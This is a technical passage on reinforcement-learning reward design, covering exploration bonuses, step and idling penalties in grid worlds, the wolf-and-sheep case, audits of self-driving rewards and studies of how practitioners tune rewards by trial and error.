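Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four bonuses across different kinds of input in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes with keys and doors. They trained each agent for 40 million frames and repeated each run with five random seeds. When the agent received a compact code for each nearby cell, the count bonus learned fastest in every maze. When the agent received images, a version of this bonus that counted groups of similar images did poorly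 in most mazes, probably because the groups reflected irrelevant pixel details.

A bonus for acting unpredictably worked better with images. In easy mazes, however, it led agents to explore when they no longer needed to, so they took longer to find the best route. Another bonus rewarded agents for learning skills that a second network could tell apart. These agents often gathered in corners and other easily recognised places. Even after further training on the task reward, they scored worse than agents that never had a bonus.

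### When never finishing is the better choice

Short arithmetic shows how large a bonus has to be before it outweighs the task. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. The agent also earns a bonus of b on every step, including the last, and the bonus never fades. An agent one step from the goal has two plans to compare:

- Finish now: 10 + b.
- Never finish: b × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10b.

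Never finishing is better when 10b exceeds 10 + b, which means b is more than about 1.11. The threshold is the same for an agent further from the goal, because it earns the same bonuses before the final step under either plan. If the final step earns no bonus, the threshold is 1. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 lowers the threshold from 1.11 to about 0.10, so making the agent more far-sighted may also make it less likely to finish.

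As with the circling bicycle, behaviour alone can't show whether the reward is at fault. An agent that never leaves a television is following the best plan if the steady bonus is 1.2, but has failed to learn the value of the goal if the bonus is 1.

A bonus that fades only delays the agent from finishing the task, but the delay can be long. With a count bonus and β = 5, each state earns more than 1.11 on each of its first 20 visits. If the agent can wander among 100 such states, it can put off finishing for about 2,000 steps, and a designer who stops training before then might conclude that the agent will never finish.

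### Why the bonus obstructs diagnosis

The exploration bonus that shaped an agent's behaviour may have disappeared by the time a designer examines the trained agent. Suppose a count bonus, which shrinks as the agent revisits a state, draws the agent into a corridor, where it finds a task reward of 1. The goal, worth 10, is in the opposite direction. By the time the bonus has faded, the agent has learned to go down the corridor for the small reward, so it keeps going there and never finds the goal.

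The designer measures the bonus in the corridor and finds that it is almost zero. She switches the bonus off, and the agent behaves exactly as before. Both tests seem to rule out the bonus as the cause, even though the agent might never have entered the corridor without it. To find the cause, she would need either a new agent trained without the bonus or a record of the bonus from early in training.

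Even a log of the bonuses can mislead. Random Network Distillation (RND) computes each bonus from a prediction error, then divides it by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary, to keep the bonuses on a consistent scale. The same prediction error can therefore produce different bonuses at different times, so the designer needs to log the divisor too.

A vanishing bonus can also leave an agent stuck. In the billion-frame runs, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw scores on the hard games level off and sometimes fall. They suggest that the bonus may have collapsed, leaving the agents little incentive to explore. An agent that ignores new places may have used up its bonus, but the cause may also be too small a β or a penalty in the reward that outweighs the bonus.

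The other difficulty is that an agent can earn the bonus and the task reward with the same movements. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games using only a prediction-error bonus, without the game score. With the better of two versions of the bonus, the agents still outscored a random player in 75% of the games.

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. As the agent removed bricks, the remaining pattern became harder to predict, so the agent earned a larger bonus. Losing all its lives reset the wall to a familiar pattern, so it learned to stay alive. If an agent trained on both the score and the bonus plays Breakout well, a designer can't tell from its play which of the two it learned from. A designer who saw it avoiding death could easily attribute this to a penalty for losing lives.

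The bonus and the task reward can also favour different behaviour without an obvious symptom. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they reached a limit of the game software, which began to cycle through background colours. In a normal match, an agent that prolonged rallies for the bonus would look like a careful defender. Retraining without the bonus would reveal the difference only if the task reward alone didn't also teach the agent to play defensively.

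### Separate, constrained and potential-based bonuses

Burda and colleagues had the RND agent estimate task rewards and exploration bonuses separately, which is possible because the return is the sum of the two. One output of the agent's network estimated V_E, the future task reward from the current state, and another estimated V_I, the future bonus. The agent learned from their sum, V = V_E + V_I.

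The split let the team use different discount factors, 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. They also let the bonus return continue past "game over", since an agent that expects to lose all future novelty when it dies may become too cautious. Doing the same with the task reward would be risky, because the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

The performance benefits were modest. Continuing the bonus past "game over" helped agents find more rooms but made little difference to their scores. When both rewards stopped at "game over", agents with two estimates did slightly worse than agents with one. The split was more useful for diagnosis. The team could tell from V_E that the agents started playing with skulls after collecting the game rewards they knew how to get. A designer could only have guessed this from the total. But V_I reflects the current bonus,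 so it can't explain a habit that began with a bonus that has since faded. The split also doesn't stop the agent from pursuing the bonus, because the agent still learns from the sum.

Chen and colleagues tried to stop it with a constraint. They required an agent trained on both rewards to earn as much task reward as the best agent trained on the task alone. Since nobody knows that maximum in advance, their method, EIPO, trains both kinds of policy and compares them. The combined policy maximises

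(1 + α)·r + b

If the policy trained with the bonus earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus matters less. The reverse happens if it earns more.

They first tested this in a small two-dimensional world. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent at a spot near the top, while objects appeared in random places along a corridor at the bottom. RND agents were distracted by the objects and did worse than agents with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent explored, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the task reward. EIPO agents did better than RND agents and slightly better than agents with no bonus.

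Across the 61 Atari games, the probability that EIPO outscored training on the task reward alone was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RND. In the games where the team tested several fixed bonus weights, no single weight worked well on all of them. The team also couldn't predict the best weight from a game's difficulty. James Bond is considered easy to explore, but a large weight worked better there than a small one. Reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule helped, but EIPO still outscored this method with a probability of 0.59. In a few games, such as Carnival, the agent needed more exploration late in training, which a schedule that only reduces the bonus can't provide.

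The evidence is weaker for games where exploration is hardest. EIPO's average score on these games was slightly higher than RND's, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Gains were also less consistent when a prediction-error bonus replaced RND, possibly because EIPO's own settings needed tuning again. A designer could at least log α to see when the bonus had the most weight, which isn't possible with a fixed β.

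Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, offers another approach. The designer uses the novelty of the current situation as its potential Φ, so that the agent gains γ·Φ on arrival and loses Φ on leaving. Suppose γ is 0.9, the television always has a novelty of 2, and the goal is one step away. With an ordinary bonus, staying is worth 20 and finishing is worth 12. With the potential-based form, and a potential of 0 at the end of the episode, the returns are:

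- Stay forever: (0.9 × 2 − 2) / (1 − 0.9) = −2.
- Finish now: 10 − 2 = 8.

Finishing is now better by 10, exactly as it would be with no bonus.

Novelty changes during training, so the designer has to make sure that the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Suppose the program uses a count bonus as the potential and updates the count from 3 to 4 between arrival and departure. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 1/√3, or 0.58, when it arrives and loses only 1/√4, or 0.50, when it leaves. This leaves a net gain of 0.08, so the guarantee no longer holds.

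In a correct version, the gains and losses cancel, so an agent with accurate value estimates has no reason to seek novelty. The bonus can guide exploration only while the estimates are wrong, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this lasts long enough for an agent to find a goal as remote as those in Montezuma's Revenge.

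## Penalties for idling: a grid world solved for several values

A common way to stop an agent from wandering or idling is to penalize it for every step. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig show how much the agent's behaviour depends on the size of that penalty in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010). They solved a small grid world exactly for several penalty values, so none of the odd behaviour below comes from failed learning.

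### The grid and its thresholds

The grid has four columns and three rows. The square (3,1) is in the third column of the bottom row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

On each step the agent chooses up, down, left or right. It moves in that direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If it hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Each step on an ordinary square earns a reward r, which is −0.04 in the standard version. Rewards aren't discounted.

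| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all: beside the −1 exit, push directly away from it, even into a wall |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from (3,1), but accept some risk on the squares beside the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, including the shortcut past the −1 exit |
| Below −1.6284 | Run for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |

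Six more policies are best for other ranges, and Russell and Norvig leave finding them as an exercise. Editions of the book print different thresholds. Solving the grid again reproduces −0.0221 and −0.0850 but gives slightly lower values for the other two, about −0.453 and −1.650.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, concludes that, in general, better conditions make the best policy more conservative. In Gao's version of the harshest case, an agent on (3,2), right beside the −1 exit, still heads for the +1 exit. That is correct only for step rewards down to about −1.65. At −2, heading for the −1 exit is worth about −3.6, while heading for the +1 exit is worth about −3.9.

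Someone watching the agent from the start square would miss most of these differences. For any r between about −0.73 and 0, the best route from there is up the left side and along the top row. The policies differ only on squares the agent reaches by slipping, and it slips from the start onto (2,1) in about one episode in nine. A designer could watch several runs without a slip and not learn whether her agent is cautious or reckless.

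### Where the thresholds come from

An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* hints that the value of any fixed policy is a straight line in r. Without discounting, a policy that always reaches an exit is worth

(chance of +1) − (chance of −1) + r × (expected number of steps)

A threshold is a point where the lines for two policies cross. Take (4,1), the corner square directly below the −1 exit, and suppose the agent follows the no-risk policy everywhere else. It has two moves worth comparing:

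- Push down into the edge. The agent can't fall into the −1 exit, but it stays put until it happens to slip left, which takes ten steps on average. It always reaches the +1, after 20.3 steps on average, so this is worth 1 + 20.3r.
- Move left. The agent slips into the −1 exit one time in nine, and the average episode lasts 10.3 steps. This is worth 0.78 + 10.3r.

The two moves are equally good at r = −0.0221, the threshold in the book. When the penalty per step is smaller than that, pushing into the edge is the better move, even though it looks like a malfunction.

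The same calculation for (3,1) gives 0.948 + 8.42r for the long way round and 0.756 + 4.13r for the shortcut. These lines cross at about r = −0.045, close to the standard value of −0.04, where the long way is worth 0.611 and the shortcut 0.591. A designer who raised the penalty from 0.04 to 0.05, perhaps to speed up training, would get an agent that takes the shortcut past the bad exit.

### Adding a constant to every step

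It may seem odd that r matters at all, since the agent gets it on every ordinary square whatever it does. If episodes never ended, it wouldn't matter. Adding a constant k to every step would add

k + γ·k + γ²·k + … = k / (1 − γ)

to the return of every plan, so the ranking of the plans would stay the same. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a k of −1, every plan would lose 10.

When the agent can end the episode, the constant adds k × (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ) to the return of a plan that lasts N steps. With the same k and γ as before, a plan that ends after two steps loses 1.9 and one that ends after ten loses 6.51. A negative constant therefore gives the agent a reason to end the episode early, while a positive one gives it a reason to stay.

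A designer could cancel the effect by adding a single penalty of k / (1 − γ) just after the episode ends, to account for the steps the agent avoided. But then the per-step penalty would no longer give the agent any reason to hurry.

Adding a constant to the reward once per episode doesn't change the best policy. Hahsler's *MDP* solves the same grid in code, but charges 0.04 for each move between ordinary squares instead of for each step spent on one, so every episode that reaches an exit has one fewer charge. This raises the value of every ordinary square by 0.04 (the start square goes from 0.705 to 0.745) and leaves the best policy unchanged. Logs from the two versions would show different returns for identical behaviour.

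### Paying the agent to stay alive

A positive r is a survival bonus, so the best plan is never to leave. Russell and Norvig point out that the total reward is then infinite, which can make the standard solution methods fail unless the rewards are discounted.

With discounting, a survival bonus works like an exploration bonus that never fades. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.01 per step outweighs the +1 for the good exit, and a designer could easily overlook a term that small.

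This reward doesn't require the agent to move. Gao's solution shows that every direction is equally good on most squares, so the agent may wander, pace, or push against a wall forever. If one square gives more reward than the others, standing still can become strictly better than moving. Russell and Norvig describe a variant in which (1,1) gives a reward of 0.1 and the other ordinary squares give 0.01. An agent that does its best to stay on (1,1) gets the highest average reward.

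Penalizing other squares doesn't necessarily make an agent exit. Another exercise in the chapter has a 3-by-3 grid with an exit worth +10 and a discount factor of 0.99. Every other square has a reward of -1, except for one corner, whose reward the reader varies. When that reward is +3, an agent that stays in or near the corner has an expected return of roughly 250, so it has no reason to take the exit.

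The alive bonus for the legged robots in *HLO-AMP* therefore needs careful balancing. If it is too small, the robot may still gain by falling over early, and if it is too large, the robot may do best by staying upright and ignoring the task.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

The clearest reported case of an agent ending its episode to escape a step penalty comes from a wolf-and-sheep game that went viral in China. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* summarises a Chinese press article about it. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 every second. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolf had become worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock.

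Hitting the rock carried the same penalty as ten seconds of chasing. Without discounting, catching a sheep after T seconds is worth 10 − 0.1T, which is better than the −1 for crashing immediately if T is below 110. A wolf that could hunt therefore scored higher by hunting. But if a chase takes 20 seconds and succeeds with probability p, it is worth 10p − 2, which is better than −1 only if p is above 0.1. A wolf that catches a sheep less than one time in ten does better by crashing, and then, like the agent that jumped into the pit, it gets no more practice.

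ChinAI describes the system as misspecified, meaning that the reward was wrong. The designer, who went by Sdust, instead blamed too little training. With more iterations the wolf learned to catch sheep, which supports Sdust's diagnosis. The evidence is thin because it is the designer's own account, relayed by the press, and includes no catch rates. Many people on social media saw the wolf as a burnt-out young worker who had given up.

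### What counts as doing nothing

An agent can escape a step penalty only by ending the episode, but it can escape an inaction penalty by doing anything the designer didn't define as idling, even if it's useless.

To a learning agent, doing nothing is just another action, and saving effort is no advantage unless the reward makes it one. Some environments don't offer that action. In the textbook grid, for example, the agent has to choose a direction on every step. Hahsler's code includes an action called "None", but an agent can only use it after reaching an exit, when the episode is already over. A penalty for choosing "None" would never apply, even to an agent that pushed against a wall for a thousand steps.

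Each definition of inaction has its own way out, and each also penalises something the designer may want.

| Inaction means that the agent… | Way to escape | Useful behaviour that it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| chose the do-nothing action | Choose a move with no effect, such as pushing a wall | Waiting for a door to open |
| did not change position | Pace between two cells | Holding still where moving is dangerous |
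| got no closer to the goal on this step | Step back and forward in turn, which halves the penalty | Detours around obstacles |
| set no new record for closeness | Creep forward in tiny steps | The whole of a detour until it pays off |

Under the second definition, a penalty meant to discourage idling would make the agent reckless in the textbook grid. Suppose r is −0.01, so the best move on (4,1) is to push down into the edge. That is worth about 0.122 more than moving left, but it leaves the agent in place for about nine more steps. An extra penalty of just over 0.013 for each step without a change of position cancels the advantage, so the agent moves left instead and falls into the −1 exit one time in nine.

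If an agent jitters, or rapidly alternates between opposite moves, after an inaction penalty is added, that is weak evidence that the penalty caused the behaviour, because agents without one jitter too. Agents trained on Breakout often jerk the paddle back and forth while the ball is far away. If moving left and then right returns the agent to where it was and incurs no penalty, the Q-values of moving and resting are almost equal, so tiny estimation errors determine which it does. A small penalty for movement would break the tie, but it would also give the agent a reason to stand still.

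### A hider that stayed in the corner

*Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, a hobby project with a fully published design, shows how easily people can misread idleness. A seeker chases a slightly faster hider around a square arena for up to 200 steps. In the simplest version, the hider's only rewards are +6 for surviving to the end and −10 for being caught. When the experimenter trained both agents with the PPO algorithm, the hider camped in a corner.

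The results suggest that camping isn't optimal, though the project page calls it technically optimal because it maximises the distance from the seeker. When every hider played against every seeker from 16 training set-ups, the camping hider survived only 7% of the time. The reward didn't require camping. A hider that learned better from the same reward, using a different algorithm called SAC, survived 87% of the time, more than any other hider in the test.

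Training probably gave the camping hider little incentive to change, because its opponent was also poor and caught it in only about 20% of episodes. A designer who looked only at the training scores would have seen a hider that usually won.

In another version, the experimenter gave the hider 0.005 for every step on which its speed exceeded 1, and a penalty of up to 0.02 per step for being close to a wall. The speed bonus works like an inaction penalty, because it is the same as giving the hider 0.005 on every step and subtracting it whenever its speed is 1 or less. The experimenter credits these two terms with preventing the camping. But the same version also rewarded the hider for keeping its distance and the seeker for closing in, and no version included the wall penalty without the speed bonus. Either term alone may have prevented the camping, or the distance rewards may have.

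The hider's top speed was 9.2, so it could have collected the full speed bonus by moving around at only a ninth of that speed. The project reports no such behaviour. One reason may be that the bonus adds up to at most 1 over an episode, while being caught instead of surviving reduces the total reward by 16.

### Repairs and their costs

Instead of punishing idleness, a designer can reward progress. A potential-based bonus for progress can't change the best policy, as long as the designer handles episode endings correctly, but it needs a sensible measure of progress. Counting squares in the textbook grid puts (3,1) three moves from the +1 exit and (1,2) four moves away, yet (1,2) is the better square, with a value of 0.762 against 0.611 at r = −0.04. Used as a potential, this misleading measure can at worst slow learning down. Used in an ordinary penalty, it can change the agent's behavior: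 a penalty of just 0.02 for each step away from the exit is enough to make the agent take the risky shortcut from (3,1).

The tag project instead gave each agent an exploration bonus for every new cell of the arena it visited. According to the project's author, the bonus led the two agents away from each other and interfered with the chase.

A time limit is worth using because it stops an idle agent from wasting training time, but it needs to be handled correctly because it also determines the total penalty for idling. Hahsler tested a random policy on the grid with a limit of 100 moves. It scored −4 in all 1,000 episodes because it never reached an exit and lost 0.04 on every move. With a limit of 20 moves, it would have scored −0.8, so standing still would score better than going straight to the −1 exit.

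If the limit on episode length exists only for convenience, the learning algorithm should treat the task as continuing after the cut-off. It should add the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped, so that the agent still takes into account the penalties for further idling. The drawback is that this estimate may be badly wrong early in training.

If the deadline is a real part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. In Russell and Norvig's example, an agent on (3,1) with three steps left has to go up, past the −1 exit, to have any chance of reaching the +1. With 100 steps left, it can safely go left. A clock that counts down from 100 turns the grid's nine ordinary squares into 900 situations, and the agent has to learn what to do in each.

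**A constraint can replace the penalty.** The designer can have the agent maximise the task reward while being idle on, say, at most 5% of steps. A typical algorithm raises the weight of a penalty while the agent is over the limit and lowers it otherwise, much as EIPO adjusts the weight of the task reward. The designer then chooses an interpretable limit instead of guessing a weight, and she can follow the weight in the training log.

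The agent also has to learn to estimate how often it will be idle, and the constraint has the same loopholes as the definition of idleness it uses. If the agent can't yet meet the limit, the weight on the penalty keeps rising until the penalty outweighs everything else. An agent that can end its own episodes may then learn, like the wolf, to run straight into a rock, which ends the episode without any idle steps.

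## Tuning by hand: self-driving rewards and an experiment with experts

The thresholds in the textbook grid came from solving it exactly, which nobody can do for a car in traffic. For larger tasks, designers usually find their weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way.

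### An audit of self-driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020 and examined ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully stated its learning problem, meaning the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. The team had to write to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. Such details can change what a reward means. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a car parked for 50 seconds loses 50 points if a step lasts 100 milliseconds, but 12.5 if it lasts 400.

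Eight of the research groups also explained how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the terms by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, most of which need no training run. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault:

1. **Unsafe shaping.** Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result, and ask whether anything guarantees that they leave the best policy unchanged.
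2. **Wrong preferences.** Find two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, and check that their returns agree.
3. **Wrong risk tolerance.** Work out how often the agent could crash before parking would earn more than driving.
4. **Loopholes.** When a trained agent does something odd, compare the return of that run with the return of the same run minus the odd part. If the odd run scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.

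The other four are warning signs:

5. **Missing outcomes.** A reward for progress with no term for comfort gives the car no reason to avoid jerky driving.
6. **Outcomes counted twice.** A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent.
7. **Trial-and-error tuning.**
8. **An incomplete description of the problem.**

The fourth check is the most relevant to diagnosis because it helps separate a faulty reward from failed learning. If the odd run scores lower than the corrected one, the reward already favours the better behaviour, but the agent hasn't learned it.

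At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards, for example for staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. Of the ten papers that the team examined closely, eight used shaping rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the reward for the task itself. It is often easy to think of a case where such a term does harm. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One group that trained an agent on a racing game acknowledged that its car took poor racing lines partly because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

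Most of the eight papers also judged their agents by measures other than the return. So when an agent crashed often, readers can't tell whether crashing earned a high return or the agent had learned badly.

A plausible reward term can fail the second check too. Suppose a taxi service earns reward for the share of the route it covers. A service that drops off every passenger halfway earns an average of 0.5 per trip, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

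### How often a car may crash before parking pays better

To test the ten rewards, the team compared three drives. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second it stays parked, and in the third it arrives safely. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to estimate the returns, and three of them look like this:

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
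|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. In the roundabout task, the penalty for a crash is 10, and a car at the ideal speed gains 5 every tenth of a second, so it offsets the penalty in a fifth of a second. In CARLA, the car gains 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for complete damage, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the penalty for wrecking the car.

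These rewards still rank a safe arrival first, so an agent that could drive perfectly would not crash. They cause problems when the agent can't be sure of arriving and has to choose between a risky drive and staying put.

The intersection reward does rank parking above crashing, and we can calculate how much risk it allows. The agent loses 0.01 on every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. The time limit is 20 seconds, or 100 steps, and a successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

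- Crash halfway: −0.01 × 10 − 10 = −10.1.
- Stay parked: −0.01 × 100 = −1.
- Cross safely: −0.01 × 20 + 1 = 0.8.

Let p be the probability of crossing safely. Driving and parking earn the same when

0.8p − 10.1 × (1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The agent does better by driving as long as it crashes less than about once in six attempts. A crossing is only 20 metres long, so Knox and colleagues convert this to one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

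They left out discounting, although the agent used a discount factor of 0.99. Including it only changes the answer to about one crash in eight. The time limit makes a bigger difference. The same researchers allowed 60 seconds when the view was blocked, perhaps so the car could wait for a clear view. The longer limit lowers the return for parking to −3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the agent can crash about one time in three before parking becomes the better choice, so the longer limit makes reckless driving more attractive.

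All nine rewards allowed more frequent collisions than the team estimated for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one was for a racing game and shouldn't be held to that standard. The strictest allowed about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager.

Raising the collision penalty could stop the agent from learning to cross. To match the teenager's roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, the intersection agent could crash at most once in 100,000 crossings, and the return for a crash would have to be about −180,000 instead of −10.1. An agent that crashes once in a thousand crossings would then average about −179 by driving and −1 by staying parked. It would learn to stay parked and get no more practice at crossing.

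This is the usual defence of mild penalties, and Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or treating the low penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Seo and colleagues also increased penalties during training for their humanoid robots. The designer must then tune a schedule as well as a weight, but she has at least written down the trade-off she ultimately wants.

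Another suggestion is to express every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. Other outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, are harder to price. The team offers this as a direction for research and did not train a car with such a reward.

### A reward tuned for one learner

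Knox and colleagues also worried that a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one agent does well may end up with a reward that suits only that agent. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, where food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent can move in four directions, eat or drink.

The agent is hungry on any step unless it ate on the previous one. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step, and the agent has to go back to the water to quench it. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't add to the score directly, but the agent can't eat for long without it.

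A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. We can write them in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The true task is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent a point whenever it isn't hungry. A designer can add shaping by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, or by penalising it for being hungry.

The team chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and threw out combinations that obviously reward the wrong thing, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of Q-values, and repeated this for different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts an estimate). They then ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true task.

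They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of reward pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Ignoring ties, those rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was 0.11 between the rankings for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05.

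With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the average total score over 1,000 new training runs was between 87,000 and 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99. The reward looks reasonable because it singles out the state in which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent's starting value estimates may explain the difference. Losing 1 on every step forever is worth −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the estimates start near 0, the agent has to lower them much further at 0.99 before they become useful.

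The team also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. Because these three take longer to train, the team tested only 107 rewards, all written by practitioners. Tau was 0.25 between PPO and A2C and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other pairs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each score is an average of ten runs, so repeating the same experiment would give a somewhat different ranking. The extreme gaps also shrink when the runs are repeated. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, the largest gap of its kind. In 30 further runs, DDQN's average was between about 95,000 and 183,000. The difference from A2C was still large, but choosing the most extreme of 107 rewards had exaggerated it.

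Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, as it did with the circling bicycle. Some rewards may therefore have fallen in the rankings because they defined a different task under the new setting, rather than because the agents learned badly. Either way, the designer can't assume that a reward still works after she changes the learner.

This also limits what an ablation can show. Suppose a designer tunes a reward while her agent uses a certain feature, then removes the feature, and the score drops. Booth and colleagues point out that the drop may only mean the reward suited the original agent. A fair test would tune the reward again without the feature.

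### Thirty practitioners

For the second part of the study, the team recruited 30 people from four American research universities who had experience with reinforcement learning. They were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty, while talking aloud about what they were doing. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

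All the available algorithms could learn from the true reward, so nobody needed shaping, but 97% of participants used it. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each.

The team tested whether the final rewards described the right task by computing the best policy for each one and checking whether it did as well as the best policy for the true reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 would have led even an agent with accurate values to do the wrong thing in at least some layouts.

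The participants' comments explain many of these failures. Most participants (83%) set the rewards by judging how good each state was. One said that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it should get the maximum, and being both was worst, so it should get −1. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, so a mediocre state it can occupy for 200 steps may be worth more than an excellent one it reaches only briefly. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this.

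One of the submitted rewards, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], seems to order the states correctly, with the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty, but the agent does better by staying at the water and never eating. If it keeps drinking, it collects about 0.5 per step. In the smaller grid, opposite corners are nine steps apart, so an agent that leaves the water has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. If it turns back whenever it gets thirsty, its trips earn roughly 0.4 per step on average, because it spends so much time walking.

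When food and water are only three steps apart, the same trips earn about 0.6 per step, so the reward works. A designer who tested only that layout would have seen nothing wrong. The participant had said during the session that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty could keep it at the water.

Subtracting 0.5 from all four numbers would not help, because every episode lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does. The resulting rewards, [−0.55, 0, 0, 0.5], include none for standing at the water, but standing there is still the best plan because it avoids the penalty for being thirsty.

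The experiment also found overfitting. The team took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, and used standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C to test every reward they had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one discarded reward beat the final choice by 20,000 points or more with at least one algorithm. That margin is 2% of the maximum conceivable score, and each participant's discarded rewards had several chances to reach it, so the 68% probably overstates how often the final choice was seriously worse.

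In some cases, though, the difference was huge. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the second reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so the size of the numbers is a likely cause. Participants could also set a factor that rescaled the reward, but the team replaced their settings with standard ones for its test. The submitted reward may therefore have worked with the participant's own settings.

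Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can then change the second reward without changing the standard she uses to judge the agent.

### Scoring the weights before training

Several of these mistakes would show up if designers compared the returns of whole episodes. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for this in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. An expert watches pairs of trajectories, each a record of what an agent did in one episode, and says which of each pair is better. The tool then calculates the return of both under the proposed reward and checks whether the one the expert preferred has the higher return.

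The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, turns these comparisons into a single score, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the expert. With 15 pairs, no ties and three disagreements, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. A designer can check new weights immediately, without any training.

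The team asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights in a version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see the return of every clip under their current weights, and six also saw the TAC score. The team then trained agents on each final reward and counted how often they landed on the pad in 125 test episodes per reward.

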